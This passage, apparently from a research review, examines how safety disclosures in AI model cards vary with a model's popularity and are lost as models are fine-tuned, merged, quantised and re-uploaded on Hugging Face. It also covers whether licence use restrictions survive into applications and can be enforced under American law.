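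The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. To measure how far the two groups differed overall, the researchers used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Take one card at random from each group. Delta is the probability that the popular model's card is the longer one, minus the probability that it is the shorter one:

δ = P(popular card longer) − P(popular card shorter)

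Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to have longer cards. Here it was 0.296, a small effect by the usual convention. If we ignore ties, the chance that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen less popular one is about 65% ((1 + 0.296) / 2), compared with 50% if delta were 0. Ranking the models by likes instead of downloads gave almost the same result, with a delta of 0.292.

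A card's length is a poor measure of how much safety information it contains. The popular cards also had more blocks of example code and more links to GitHub and research papers, with deltas between 0.26 and 0.29, so much of the extra text could be instructions for running the model. Wu and colleagues concede that their measures don't show whether a long card explains the model's limits.

The researchers read 18 popular cards more closely and found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. For example, the card for Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, has sections on misuse, limitations and bias. But the researchers didn't read a matching set of unpopular cards, so this doesn't show whether 12 out of 18 is unusually high. The 18 cards also had a median length of 1,038.5 words, more than twice the length of the typical card in the popular group.

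Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and safety-related words in their survey, which is compatible with these results. Differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in word counts (R² < 0.01), but all 500 models were popular, roughly the top 0.02% of the hub. A link that exists across the whole hub may not appear within such a select group. Automated tests also distort the download rankings at the very top, so a higher count there need not mean that more people read the card.

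The most direct comparison of risk text is also the oldest, from Liang and colleagues' 2022 data. They found a limitations section in 17.4% of all cards, compared with 22.1% for the 1,000 most-downloaded models and 39% for the top 100. They also sorted the content of these sections by theme, and multiplying their figures gives a rough estimate of how many cards contained each kind of statement.

| Content of the limitations section | Per 100 cards overall | Per 100 of the most downloaded |
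|---|---|---|
| Any limitations section | 17 | 39 |
| Disclaimers | 2 | 35 |
| Limits of the training data | 5 | 20 |
| Limits of the model | 5 | 21 |

The cards for the most popular models included more information about risks, some of which deployers could use. The difference was by far the largest for disclaimers, perhaps because developers with many users worry more about misuse and blame. Even in the top 100, most cards had no limitations section. These models date from before the chatbot boom, so the proportions may well be different today.

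There is little recent evidence that directly compares what model cards say about risks. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five chosen at random from those of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. Five trending cards are too few to estimate how often such cards assess risks, but they show that a model can attract a lot of attention while its developer says little about risks.

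Where popular models have better cards, something other than the cards may explain their popularity. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model might attract users because it performs well, and that its developers then improve the documentation because they have users. A large company might also have both the reputation to attract downloads and the staff to write a good card.

The cards that took 40 minutes each were part of an experiment that can separate these explanations. Liang and colleagues chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and added cards averaging 597 words. They compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

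They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. For the 16 models in the second batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both batches, and should have affected the comparison models as well. With so few models, a few busy automated systems could also move the average, regardless of what the cards said. The experiment leaves open whether a good card attracts users, and it can't show whether risk information does, because the new cards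 also explained what the models were for and how to use them.

How much a model card says about safety seems to depend more on who made the model than on how many people download it. When Chae and colleagues grouped the 500 cards by the similarity of their text, several of the groups corresponded to particular developers, who apparently write similar cards from one model to the next. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety-related words, while cards from Qwen tended to contain few.

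Academic habits may have a similar effect. Erfan and colleagues found content in the limitations field for 49.0% of models with both a link to a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.2% of models with neither. Researchers are used to discussing the limits of their work in papers and may copy that text to the card.

Download counts could therefore mislead a deployer who uses them to judge how well a model is documented. Qwen, the most-downloaded family of language models, accounted for 96 of the 500 models in the survey. Most of its cards were among those with the fewest safety-related words, even though the method counted "capabilities" as one.

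## What is lost when a model is fine-tuned, compressed or re-uploaded

A model card describes one set of weights. Many people who use a Qwen or Llama model have downloaded a different set, which somebody else made from the original and uploaded under a new name. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 540,838 recorded derivatives among the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025. These derivatives accounted for about 15% of downloads.

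### How people make and record derivatives

A derivative inherits another model's weights. Under the definition that Longpre and colleagues gave their annotators, sharing a design or some code isn't enough. Hugging Face recognises four types:

- A fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained further on new examples.
- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that runs only together with the base model.
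- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
- A quantised copy rounds each weight to one of a few values. At 4 bits there are sixteen, and the files shrink to about a quarter of their size.

Fine-tunes and adapters together made up 79% of the derivatives that Chen and colleagues counted, quantised copies 19% and merges 2%.

An uploader records a model's parent by entering its name in the base model field, or several names for a merge. Hugging Face lists each model's recorded derivatives and infers their type unless the uploader specifies it. Entering the parent's name doesn't copy its licence, evaluation results or warnings to the new model's page.

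Some derivatives don't fit any of the four types. Chen and colleagues found a copy of Qwen3-0.6B labelled "fine-tune", although somebody had only converted it to another file format. A careful reader would wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour might have changed.

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to link quantised versions through the base model field and "document performance differences". That advice doesn't mention retesting safety. Some uploaders haven't thought of using the field. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c of Hugging Face proposed adding it to a quantised copy of Llama 3. The uploader, bartowski, liked the result and promised to include the field from then on.

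### A chain of four models

Suppose a company releases model A. In the model card, the company reports that A refused 97 of 100 harmful requests in a test, and warns that A invents legal citations. The licence forbids using A for medical advice. An engineer fine-tunes A on customer-service conversations to make B. A hobbyist merges B with a storytelling model to make C. Somebody else uploads D, a 4-bit copy of C that runs on a laptop.

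| Step | Carries over automatically | The uploader has to copy or write | May no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (fine-tune) | Much of A's behaviour, probably including the invented citations | A's name, licence terms and warning | The 97% refusal rate |
| B to C (merge) | Some mixture of both parents' behaviour | Both parents' names, licences and warnings, and the merging method | Every test result for either parent |
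| C to D (4-bit copy) | Roughly C's behaviour | C's name, licence terms and warnings, and the compression method | Refusal rates and other scores |

Upload software may fill in some metadata, but somebody still has to copy the warning about citations three times for it to reach D's card. The flaw itself can carry over without anyone copying it. When Qin and colleagues attacked text classifiers and the models fine-tuned from them, 71.3% of the altered inputs that caused errors in the parent also caused errors in the child. Information about a parent's known failures is therefore worth passing on even after retraining.

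The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) teach students that the most important details to include on a card are the exact base model and revision for an adapter, and the base licence and merging procedure for a merged model. With these details, a reader could at least find the right documents for each component.

A deployer who finds D has to follow three links to reach A's card. Real chains can be much longer. Chen and colleagues report an average length of six and a maximum of 40. But they counted every route through a family separately, so families with many merges raise the average.

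### How cards and licences change from parent to child

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped these chains across the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They downloaded every model's metadata and every available model card, then built family trees by linking models to the base models named in their tags. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

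To measure how similar related models are, the researchers compared the terms in their metadata using cosine similarity, giving rarer terms more weight. The score is 1 when two models use the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. Fine-tuned models resembled their relatives more than they resembled random models, but two models with the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

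Siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so uploaders must tend to make the same kinds of change. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Some of the shared changes may come from software that uploaders have in common, in which case a better default setting could improve many cards at once.

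Laufer and colleagues found that nearly every model in a family had a model card, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. These figures imply that the children's cards averaged about 5,000 characters, still longer than the average of 3,576 for all cards on the hub. A child's card can also be shorter because it doesn't need to repeat the parent's architecture. Laufer and colleagues didn't count risk statements, so we can't tell from their study how many warnings disappeared.

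About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrases appeared in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantised copies, which suggests that training software wrote the text. Such a card may contain a hidden note with instructions for the uploader to proofread and complete the card, then delete the note. In January 2026 one uploader left the note in, along with a placeholder where a username should have been.

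Licences changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, or nearly 48,000 cases, generally from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and about 84% of the changes ran from an earlier licence in this order to a later one. Google's licence for earlier Gemma models came first, followed by several others that restrict use, including Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences came ninth and thirteenth, though Llama 3.3's licence, which also restricts use, came after MIT.

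When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Many uploaders may instead pick the licence they know best without reading the parent's, but we can't tell from the metadata which explanation is right.

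Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parent models, and most changes were towards English. The shorter list could be accurate for a model that was further trained only on English. But the uploader may also have listed the languages of the new training data and forgotten the others, in which case a company that serves Spanish speakers might pass over a suitable model.

### When the parent's name is missing

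Laufer and colleagues could study only the relationships that uploaders had recorded. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models had a recorded parent. Many of the rest may not derive from another model, so the figure doesn't show how many derivatives go unrecorded.

Chen and colleagues sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded 10% of text-generation models and researched by hand where each had come from. The parent field was filled in for 177 and correct for 172. Another 79 were derivatives whose uploaders had left the field blank. The field therefore gave the correct parent for 172 of 251 derivatives, or 68.5%. If each of the three uploaders in the example had the same chance of naming the parent correctly, independently of the others, the whole path from D back to A would be recorded correctly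 only about 32% of the time (0.685³).

Large companies also leave the field blank. Google's gemma-2b-it, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, had no link to the model it came from. This probably did little harm, because Google wrote the cards for both models. A blank field matters more when someone other than the original developer made the derivative and wrote only two lines about it.

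Free text in model cards doesn't reliably supply the missing information. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined a random sample of 500 cards by hand and estimated that, among those with useful information about a model's origins, fewer than half named the direct parent. Many named only the original model at the top of the family. A deployer who read a card for D that mentioned only A could find A's test results, but wouldn't learn that half of D came from a storytelling model.

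If the company finds a new flaw in A, missing links also make it harder to warn people who use models made from it, because the hub's list of derivatives omits any model whose uploader didn't fill in the field. Horwitz and colleagues argue that a complete map of model descent would let people trace a known bias from a parent to its descendants. Chae and colleagues call the separation of safety disclosures from derivatives "documentation decay", and suggest that hubs could automatically pass information about a model's ancestry to its derivatives.

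Even a correct link to a base model can break if that model is deleted. Between March and July 2025, users deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 later models with at least one deleted ancestor. An adapter may stop working if its base model is deleted. A merge or quantised copy will keep running, but its users can no longer read the original model's card on the hub.

Researchers can recover some of the missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) and found that more than half the entries for the licence and the type of derivative were blank. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. With these predictions, the number of chains of models in which a reader could see how each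 model was made rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

This works because the configuration file nearly always comes with the weights. The program can use that file to infer that somebody probably fine-tuned a model, but it can't recover a warning that nobody copied.

The predictions also offer a rough check on whether recorded chains are typical. After the researchers filled in the missing entries, the share of licence sequences with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. But the program was trained on models with complete entries, so it may have made the other models look more like those than they are.

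### When the parent's results no longer hold

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that the cards of derivative models often extend the base model's card. This preserves the warnings, but it can also preserve test results that no longer hold for the new model. If a derivative's card repeats that the base model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests, a reader may well assume that the derivative would too.

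Ordinary fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests, even when nobody set out to remove its safeguards. Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on popular models and on derivatives made from them. In the 19 pairs where all the weights had been retrained, the derivatives were more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to process. The attacks' success rate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher, with a median of 22. One possible reason is that a model trained to follow instructions more closely also follows the hidden ones.

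The same derivatives showed no consistent change in resistance to jailbreaks. The median success rate fell by 3 points, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 15 to a rise of 36. This wide range matters more to a deployer than the median. According to the paper's summary, full fine-tuning often amplifies jailbreak risk, but that claim is stronger than these figures support. In the 16 pairs that used adapters, the median change was 0 for prompt injection and −4 points for jailbreaks.

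A controlled experiment gives a less alarming picture of fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models on ordinary material, such as school maths problems and science questions. They tested the models with 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the material. The share of harmful answers generally rose at first and then fell. By the end, it was close to its starting level for both 8-billion-parameter models and below it for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had a higher share on average than before training.

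Some of the measured changes weren't real changes in safety. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Anyone who reruns a safety test on a derivative model therefore also needs to read some of the answers.

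Retesting one fine-tuned model doesn't show how safe other models made in the same way are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests of 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Harmfulness scores differed even when models were trained on the same data with the same settings and only the random starting point changed.

Compression can make a model refuse less often, even though, unlike fine-tuning, it isn't meant to teach the model anything. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six models and various levels of compression. In nine of them, the quality of the text improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10. The table gives some examples, in percentage points. GPTQ and AWQ are two common ways of making 4-bit copies.

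| Quantised copy | Change in text quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ copies followed this pattern. An uploader who checked only the quality of the text would have had no reason to withdraw the parent model's safety claims. The 8-bit, 6-bit and 5-bit GGUF copies did much better, and their refusal rates never moved by more than 3 percentage points. AI models judged all the answers and no human checked their judgments, but a second AI judge agreed with the first on 90% of a large sample and confirmed all the worrying cases.

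Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy can also become more cautious. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so a customer might find it less useful. Kadadekar, using a different compression method and different prompts, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused less often than the original.

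A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful replies than the original, but only when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. In that test, an AI judge rated 24.2% of the copy's replies harmful, compared with 18.0% of the original's. Human labelling gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 6 to 33). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. Kaya concludes that the effect depends on the exact rounding errors in each copy, so people can infer little about a model's safety from a "4-bit" label.

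Merges are even harder to predict. Chen and colleagues tested eight merged models and found that the models' risk scores were rarely near the average of their parents' scores. A merged model usually resembled either its safest or its riskiest parent, and it could resemble one parent on one risk and another parent on a different risk. Eight merges are too few to show which outcome is more likely, but they suggest that the uploader of C couldn't estimate its refusal rate by averaging the rates for B and the storytelling model.

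### When a link to the parent is enough

For many derivatives, a careful deployer may need little more than the parent's name. When uploaders do name the parent, they are nearly always right (97.2% in Chen and colleagues' sample). Unlike copied text, a link to the parent's card also lets readers see any corrections the developer makes later.

The evidence is strongest for light compression. Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same overall rates of harmful answers as the originals. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, didn't change the rate for either of the two models whose rates had changed in other 4-bit formats. Kadadekar found that Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by under 3 points, but rejected one of the six copies after further safety checks. A deployer who uses an 8-bit copy can reasonably start from the parent's results, at least for a model like those tested. At 4 bits, the uploader's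 choice of format and method matters.

Larger models seem to change less when compressed, but not always. Chen and colleagues saw little change in compressed models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and larger changes in much smaller ones. Yet refusal rates in Kadadekar's Mistral copies, which have 7 billion parameters, fell by 12 to 16 points. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of ordinary compression and calls their results inconclusive. These experiments also provide little evidence about the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

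The base model field names the parent but not its version, so the link leads to the parent's current card even if the derivative was made from older weights. Chen and colleagues found that 8% of models had at least one substantial update after release, while only 0.1% used the field that points to a newer version. If the developer retrains the parent, retests it and updates its card, people who follow the link from the derivative's page will read results for weights that the derivative doesn't contain.

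Deployers who have doubts about a derivative can run the same prompts on it and its parent, but Kaya's study shows how easily they could misread the results. Even with 8-bit copies, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A few prompts on which the copy misbehaves and the original doesn't are therefore weak evidence that the copy is less safe. The difference between their overall rates of misbehaviour is more informative, if there are enough prompts.

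Two developers at large technology companies told Chen and colleagues that thorough benchmark testing costs more than most users of these models can afford. Kadadekar offers a cheaper screen, which looks for changes in the wording of a model's refusals and flags suspicious copies for full testing. It flagged all ten of the worst copies and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed ones. But Kadadekar developed the screen on those same copies and says it would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

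The person who made the derivative is often better placed than a deployer to run the safety tests, since one set of results could serve everyone who downloads the model. An uploader who can't afford the tests could still state the parent model's exact version, the method used to modify it, and that nobody has repeated the safety tests. With those few lines, a deployer would know which claims about the parent to check.

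## Whether licence restrictions survive the journey

A deployer who doubts a derivative model's refusal rate can measure it again, but testing the model will not reveal that the original developer forbade its use for medical advice. Such a ban is stated only in a licence or policy, so a deployer who receives neither will not know about it.

### Licences and use policies

Chae and colleagues surveyed 500 popular models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. These licences allow almost any use as long as copies keep the licence text and notices.

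Responsible AI licences, such as OpenRAIL, generally require people who modify a model to keep its list of forbidden uses. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under such licences. Other developers write custom community licences, such as Meta's licence for Llama, which includes an acceptable use policy and some commercial conditions. Responsible AI licences and custom licences with a use policy covered 17.8% of the 500 models.

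A developer can also publish a use policy separately from the licence, as Google did for earlier Gemma models (3.4% of the 500). In all, the cards or licences of 106 models (21.2%) referred to a use policy. This count excludes 96 Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy on a website, but neither the cards nor the licences of these models mention it, so a deployer would not learn of it from a model's page. Including these models would bring the share to 40.4%.

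Responsible AI licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found them on 1% of licensed model repositories in September 2022 and 24.0% in January 2024. The paper also reports interviews with four developers who had chosen such licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and one said that adapting a licence "would have required resources that we didn't have".

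By 2025 the share of models with use restrictions had fallen. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed repositories, although it seems to use a broader definition that includes licences like Llama's. The paper describes adoption as growing, and the number of models with use restrictions did rise, from about 42,000 to nearly 79,000, but the number without them grew faster.

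Licence terms can also differ between models from the same developer. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back again. A company therefore can't assume that the terms it read for one model apply to the next.

### Following one ban to a finished product

Meta's use policy for Llama 2 and 3 forbids using the models for the "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals or groups". A company that wants to use them to write payment reminders to people in debt ought to know about this ban, because persistent or threatening reminders could amount to harassment.

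Henderson and Lemley (2025) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that anyone downloading Llama from Meta's official repository must first agree to the terms. An engineer who does so has at least had the chance to read the policy containing the ban.

Suppose the engineer makes a 4-bit copy and uploads it without a gate. The engineer ought to include Meta's terms, but people often change or omit them when they re-upload a model. A programmer then writes a free messaging tool that loads this copy by name. The programmer publishes the tool on GitHub under the MIT licence, and the debt company installs it.

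The tool's licence file contains only the MIT licence. To discover the ban, somebody at the company has to find the model's name in the code and open the copy's page on Hugging Face. If the engineer kept Meta's terms, the company could learn of the ban there. If not, it would need to follow the link to Meta's page in the base model field, which the engineer may have left blank.

The company would have learned of the ban much sooner if the programmer had used Meta's official repository, because somebody at the company would have had to accept Meta's terms before the tool could download the model.

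A company that buys the tool as an online service may have no code to inspect, so it depends on the seller to name the model. Sellers don't always do so; Cursor, for example, didn't initially name its base model.

### How often software keeps a model's terms

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to measure how often programmers keep a model's licence terms when they build it into software. The researchers call the loss or change of these terms "licence drift". They collected metadata for 1.6 million models, but limited their search for software to programs that used at least one of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.

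The researchers searched GitHub for each model's full name in files written in Python, the main language for AI work, and found 1.16 million files in 136,375 repositories. Since a name might appear only in a comment, they used a program to split each file into its working parts and look for any of 11,000 code patterns that run a model. This confirmed the use of 6,999 models. The paper gives the same number of repositories before and after this check, so it is unclear how many repositories failed it.

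They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the licence and notice files in each repository to find the software's own licence. They then sorted the licences into categories and compared each repository's licence with that of the model it used. Where both licences were known, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) broke the researchers' compatibility rules. In nearly all of these, the model had a restrictive licence and the repository had a permissive one. A repository that uses several models has several links, so this doesn't mean that 35.5% of applications were at fault.

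The researchers grouped responsible AI licences and custom licences like Llama's into one category, machine-learning licences. When a model had such a licence, the software's licence was in the same category only 0.4% of the time. The figure was 6.7% for licences that forbid commercial use and 25.3% for strong copyleft licences, which require people to release anything derived from the work on compatible terms.

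Jewitt and colleagues also built LicenseRec, a tool that looks for a licence compatible with everything an application uses. It found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts, so programmers could in principle have solved most of them by choosing a different licence for their own software. The rest would have required a different model. The figure comes from running the tool on past conflicts and doesn't mean anyone has fixed them.

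### Is a changed label a breach?

The 35.5% conflict rate depends largely on one rule. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the software a permissive one, and without these cases the rate would be only 5.3%. When the researchers applied a European Commission compatibility table to the same kind of link, it flagged just 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study flagged 1.1%. They reply, fairly, that such tables were designed for ordinary software and miss the special terms in AI licences, but this doesn't show that their own rule is right.

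Jewitt and colleagues themselves point out that machine-learning licences commonly let an application have a different licence as long as it includes the model's terms. A programmer could put the MIT licence on the messaging tool's code, add a copy of Meta's licence for the model, and comply with both. The licence would change from Llama to MIT whether or not the programmer included Meta's terms, so the change alone doesn't prove a breach.

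Many of these repositories may not contain a model. If the code only loads a model by name, the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. In that case, the programmer has licensed the Python code and hasn't necessarily tried to relicense the model. Whether the repository has to include the model's terms depends on how the model's licence defines distribution.

The researchers also found permissive licences in 81.5% of repositories that connect to proprietary models over the internet, which supports this reading. The programmers behind these repositories had no weights to give away, so their licences can only have covered their own code. Programmers who use open-weight models may have chosen permissive licences out of the same habit.

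Even so, few programmers seem to include the model's terms as a separate licence file. Machine-learning licences made up only 0.2% of the licences that ScanCode found in the repositories. Some may have pointed to the terms in a README file, which this scan would have missed. The audit is good evidence that a deployer can't learn a model's restrictions from the licence of the software around it, but weaker evidence that a third of these links are illegal.

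Other counts of licence conflicts should be read with similar care. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains it covers. The most common conflict between software and a model involved software with no licence and a model under Apache 2.0. Some of these cases may have arisen only because a programmer neglected to choose a licence.

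A definite licence label can also hide uncertainty. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) covers 232,270 chains, and in 91,067 of them (39%) a component with an unknown licence led to a later one with a definite licence. A deployer who reads "MIT" at the end of such a chain cannot tell from the label that an earlier component's terms are unknown.

### Permissive licences lose their terms too

Permissive licences require much less of people, but their conditions get lost too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. They left out models with no likes, unless a better-liked model derived from them. They also left out applications with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. They then selected the chains in which the dataset, model and application were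 all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause.

Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 171 had the full licence text in their repositories, based on a ScanCode match of at least 90%. The other 95.8% had a licence label but not the text. One of them is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that turns sentences into numbers for search, which 907 applications in the study used. Only 132 models (3.2%) had both the licence text and a copyright notice naming the owner.

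For their second test, the researchers looked only at models that had both. They found 2,104 links from these models to applications and checked whether each application's files contained the model's copyright notice. The notice was there in 121 cases, or 5.75%.

These percentages are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different.

| Audit | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
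| 2025 | 35.5% broke the compatibility rules | 362,424 links between models and code repositories |
| 2025 | 0.4% kept the same category of licence | Links from models with machine-learning licences |
| 2025 | 86.4% had a compatible alternative | 128,568 conflicts |
| 2026 | 95.8% lacked the full licence text | 4,077 models with permissive labels |
| 2026 | 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice | 2,104 links from models with both licence text and notice to applications |

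The 95.8% figure is probably close to the truth. In a comparison with full scans of 364 model repositories, the method completely missed the licences in only 2.2% of them. The 5.75% figure is harder to interpret, because the notice had to match almost exactly and a reworded credit would count as missing. An application that only loads a model by name also may not have to reproduce the notice.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that the missing licence text matters because a permissive licence gives permission only to people who meet its conditions. Anyone who doesn't may be subject to ordinary copyright, with no right to copy the model. The researchers stress that they aren't lawyers. In practice, a developer who labelled a model "Apache 2.0" but left out the licence text would probably struggle to sue people for failing to pass it on.

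Neither the licence text nor the copyright notice contains safety warnings, but the notice names the developer, and a deployer could use that name to look up the original model card. Only about one in 17 of these applications gave the developer's name in a copyright notice.

The hub's design seems to be partly the cause. On GitHub, programmers usually put the licence in its own file, and 74.2% of the applications in the permissive chains had both the licence text and a notice. On Hugging Face, uploaders mostly just fill in the licence field. Big organisations do no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both.

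### Has the deployer agreed to anything?

Even if the ban on harassment reaches the debt company, it may not bind the company legally. Much of the best analysis of this question concerns American law. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that most restrictions of this kind would be hard to enforce. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts.

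Whether a licence binds a user depends partly on consent. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that are only linked from a web page. Meta therefore has a reasonable claim to a contract with the engineer who downloaded Llama through its gate.

The debt company never agreed to Meta's licence terms, and a contract binds only the people who enter into it. Meta might have a claim against the engineer for re-uploading the model without those terms, but would find it much harder to bring one against a company that downloaded the copy. Henderson and Lemley point out that the engineer may be an individual with little money, in which case Meta would gain little by winning.

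*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that owners who need others to comply add contracts or gated access to their licences. This would strengthen their position against people who download the model directly from them. It would help less against people who download a copy someone else has uploaded, unless the hub also required uploaders to gate every copy.

### Apache 2.0 against a separate policy

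Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use them. The licence sets conditions for passing the models on, but none of those conditions limits what people use them for. Alibaba's usage policy does restrict use, so the two documents conflict.

Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. If Alibaba complained about a company's use of Qwen3.5-9B, the company could point to the Apache licence in the repository, which allows the use. Alibaba would have to argue that the company was also bound by a policy that neither the model card nor the licence mentions.

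Alibaba could give notice of the policy by linking to it from each model card, but the licence would still permit what the policy forbids. To resolve that conflict, Alibaba would have to change the licence or withdraw the policy. A licence with use restrictions would no longer count as open source under the usual definition, and some companies might then avoid the models.

A permissive licence label can also leave out restrictions. DeepSeek has released smaller models that it made by training other developers' models on its own model's output. Chae and colleagues note that these smaller models are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base model. A deployer who reads only "MIT" could miss restrictions in the base model's terms.

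### Can anyone license weights?

More fundamentally, developers may not own anything that they can license. An open-source licence relies on copyright. The owner lets people copy the work on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks those conditions loses the permission and can be sued for infringement. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

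Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright can support licence restrictions on model weights. American copyright protects what a human author has created, and no person chooses the billions of numbers in a model. The developer picks the data and the training method, and an automated process sets the values. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights arguably fall into that category, as a set of instructions for turning an input into an output.

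Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley's answer to this objection is that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

The paper also considers whether a developer could claim copyright in the training data as a collection, or in the code that runs the model. It treats the first claim as weak because developers mostly gather other people's material automatically. The second is stronger but of little use, since users can run the same weights with different software.

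No court has settled the question. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, also finds that weights fit poorly into existing categories of intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar difficulties in Canada and the European Union.

If they are right, Meta couldn't sue the debt company for infringing copyright in the weights, and would have to rely on contract. Even a claim under a valid contract might fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are effectively copyright claims. US appeals courts disagree about when this happens. The Seventh Circuit has been more willing to let contract claims proceed than the Second and Sixth, and perhaps the Ninth. A ban on harassment would be more likely to be enforceable than a ban on building a competing model, because it concerns the purpose of the use and not just the copying.

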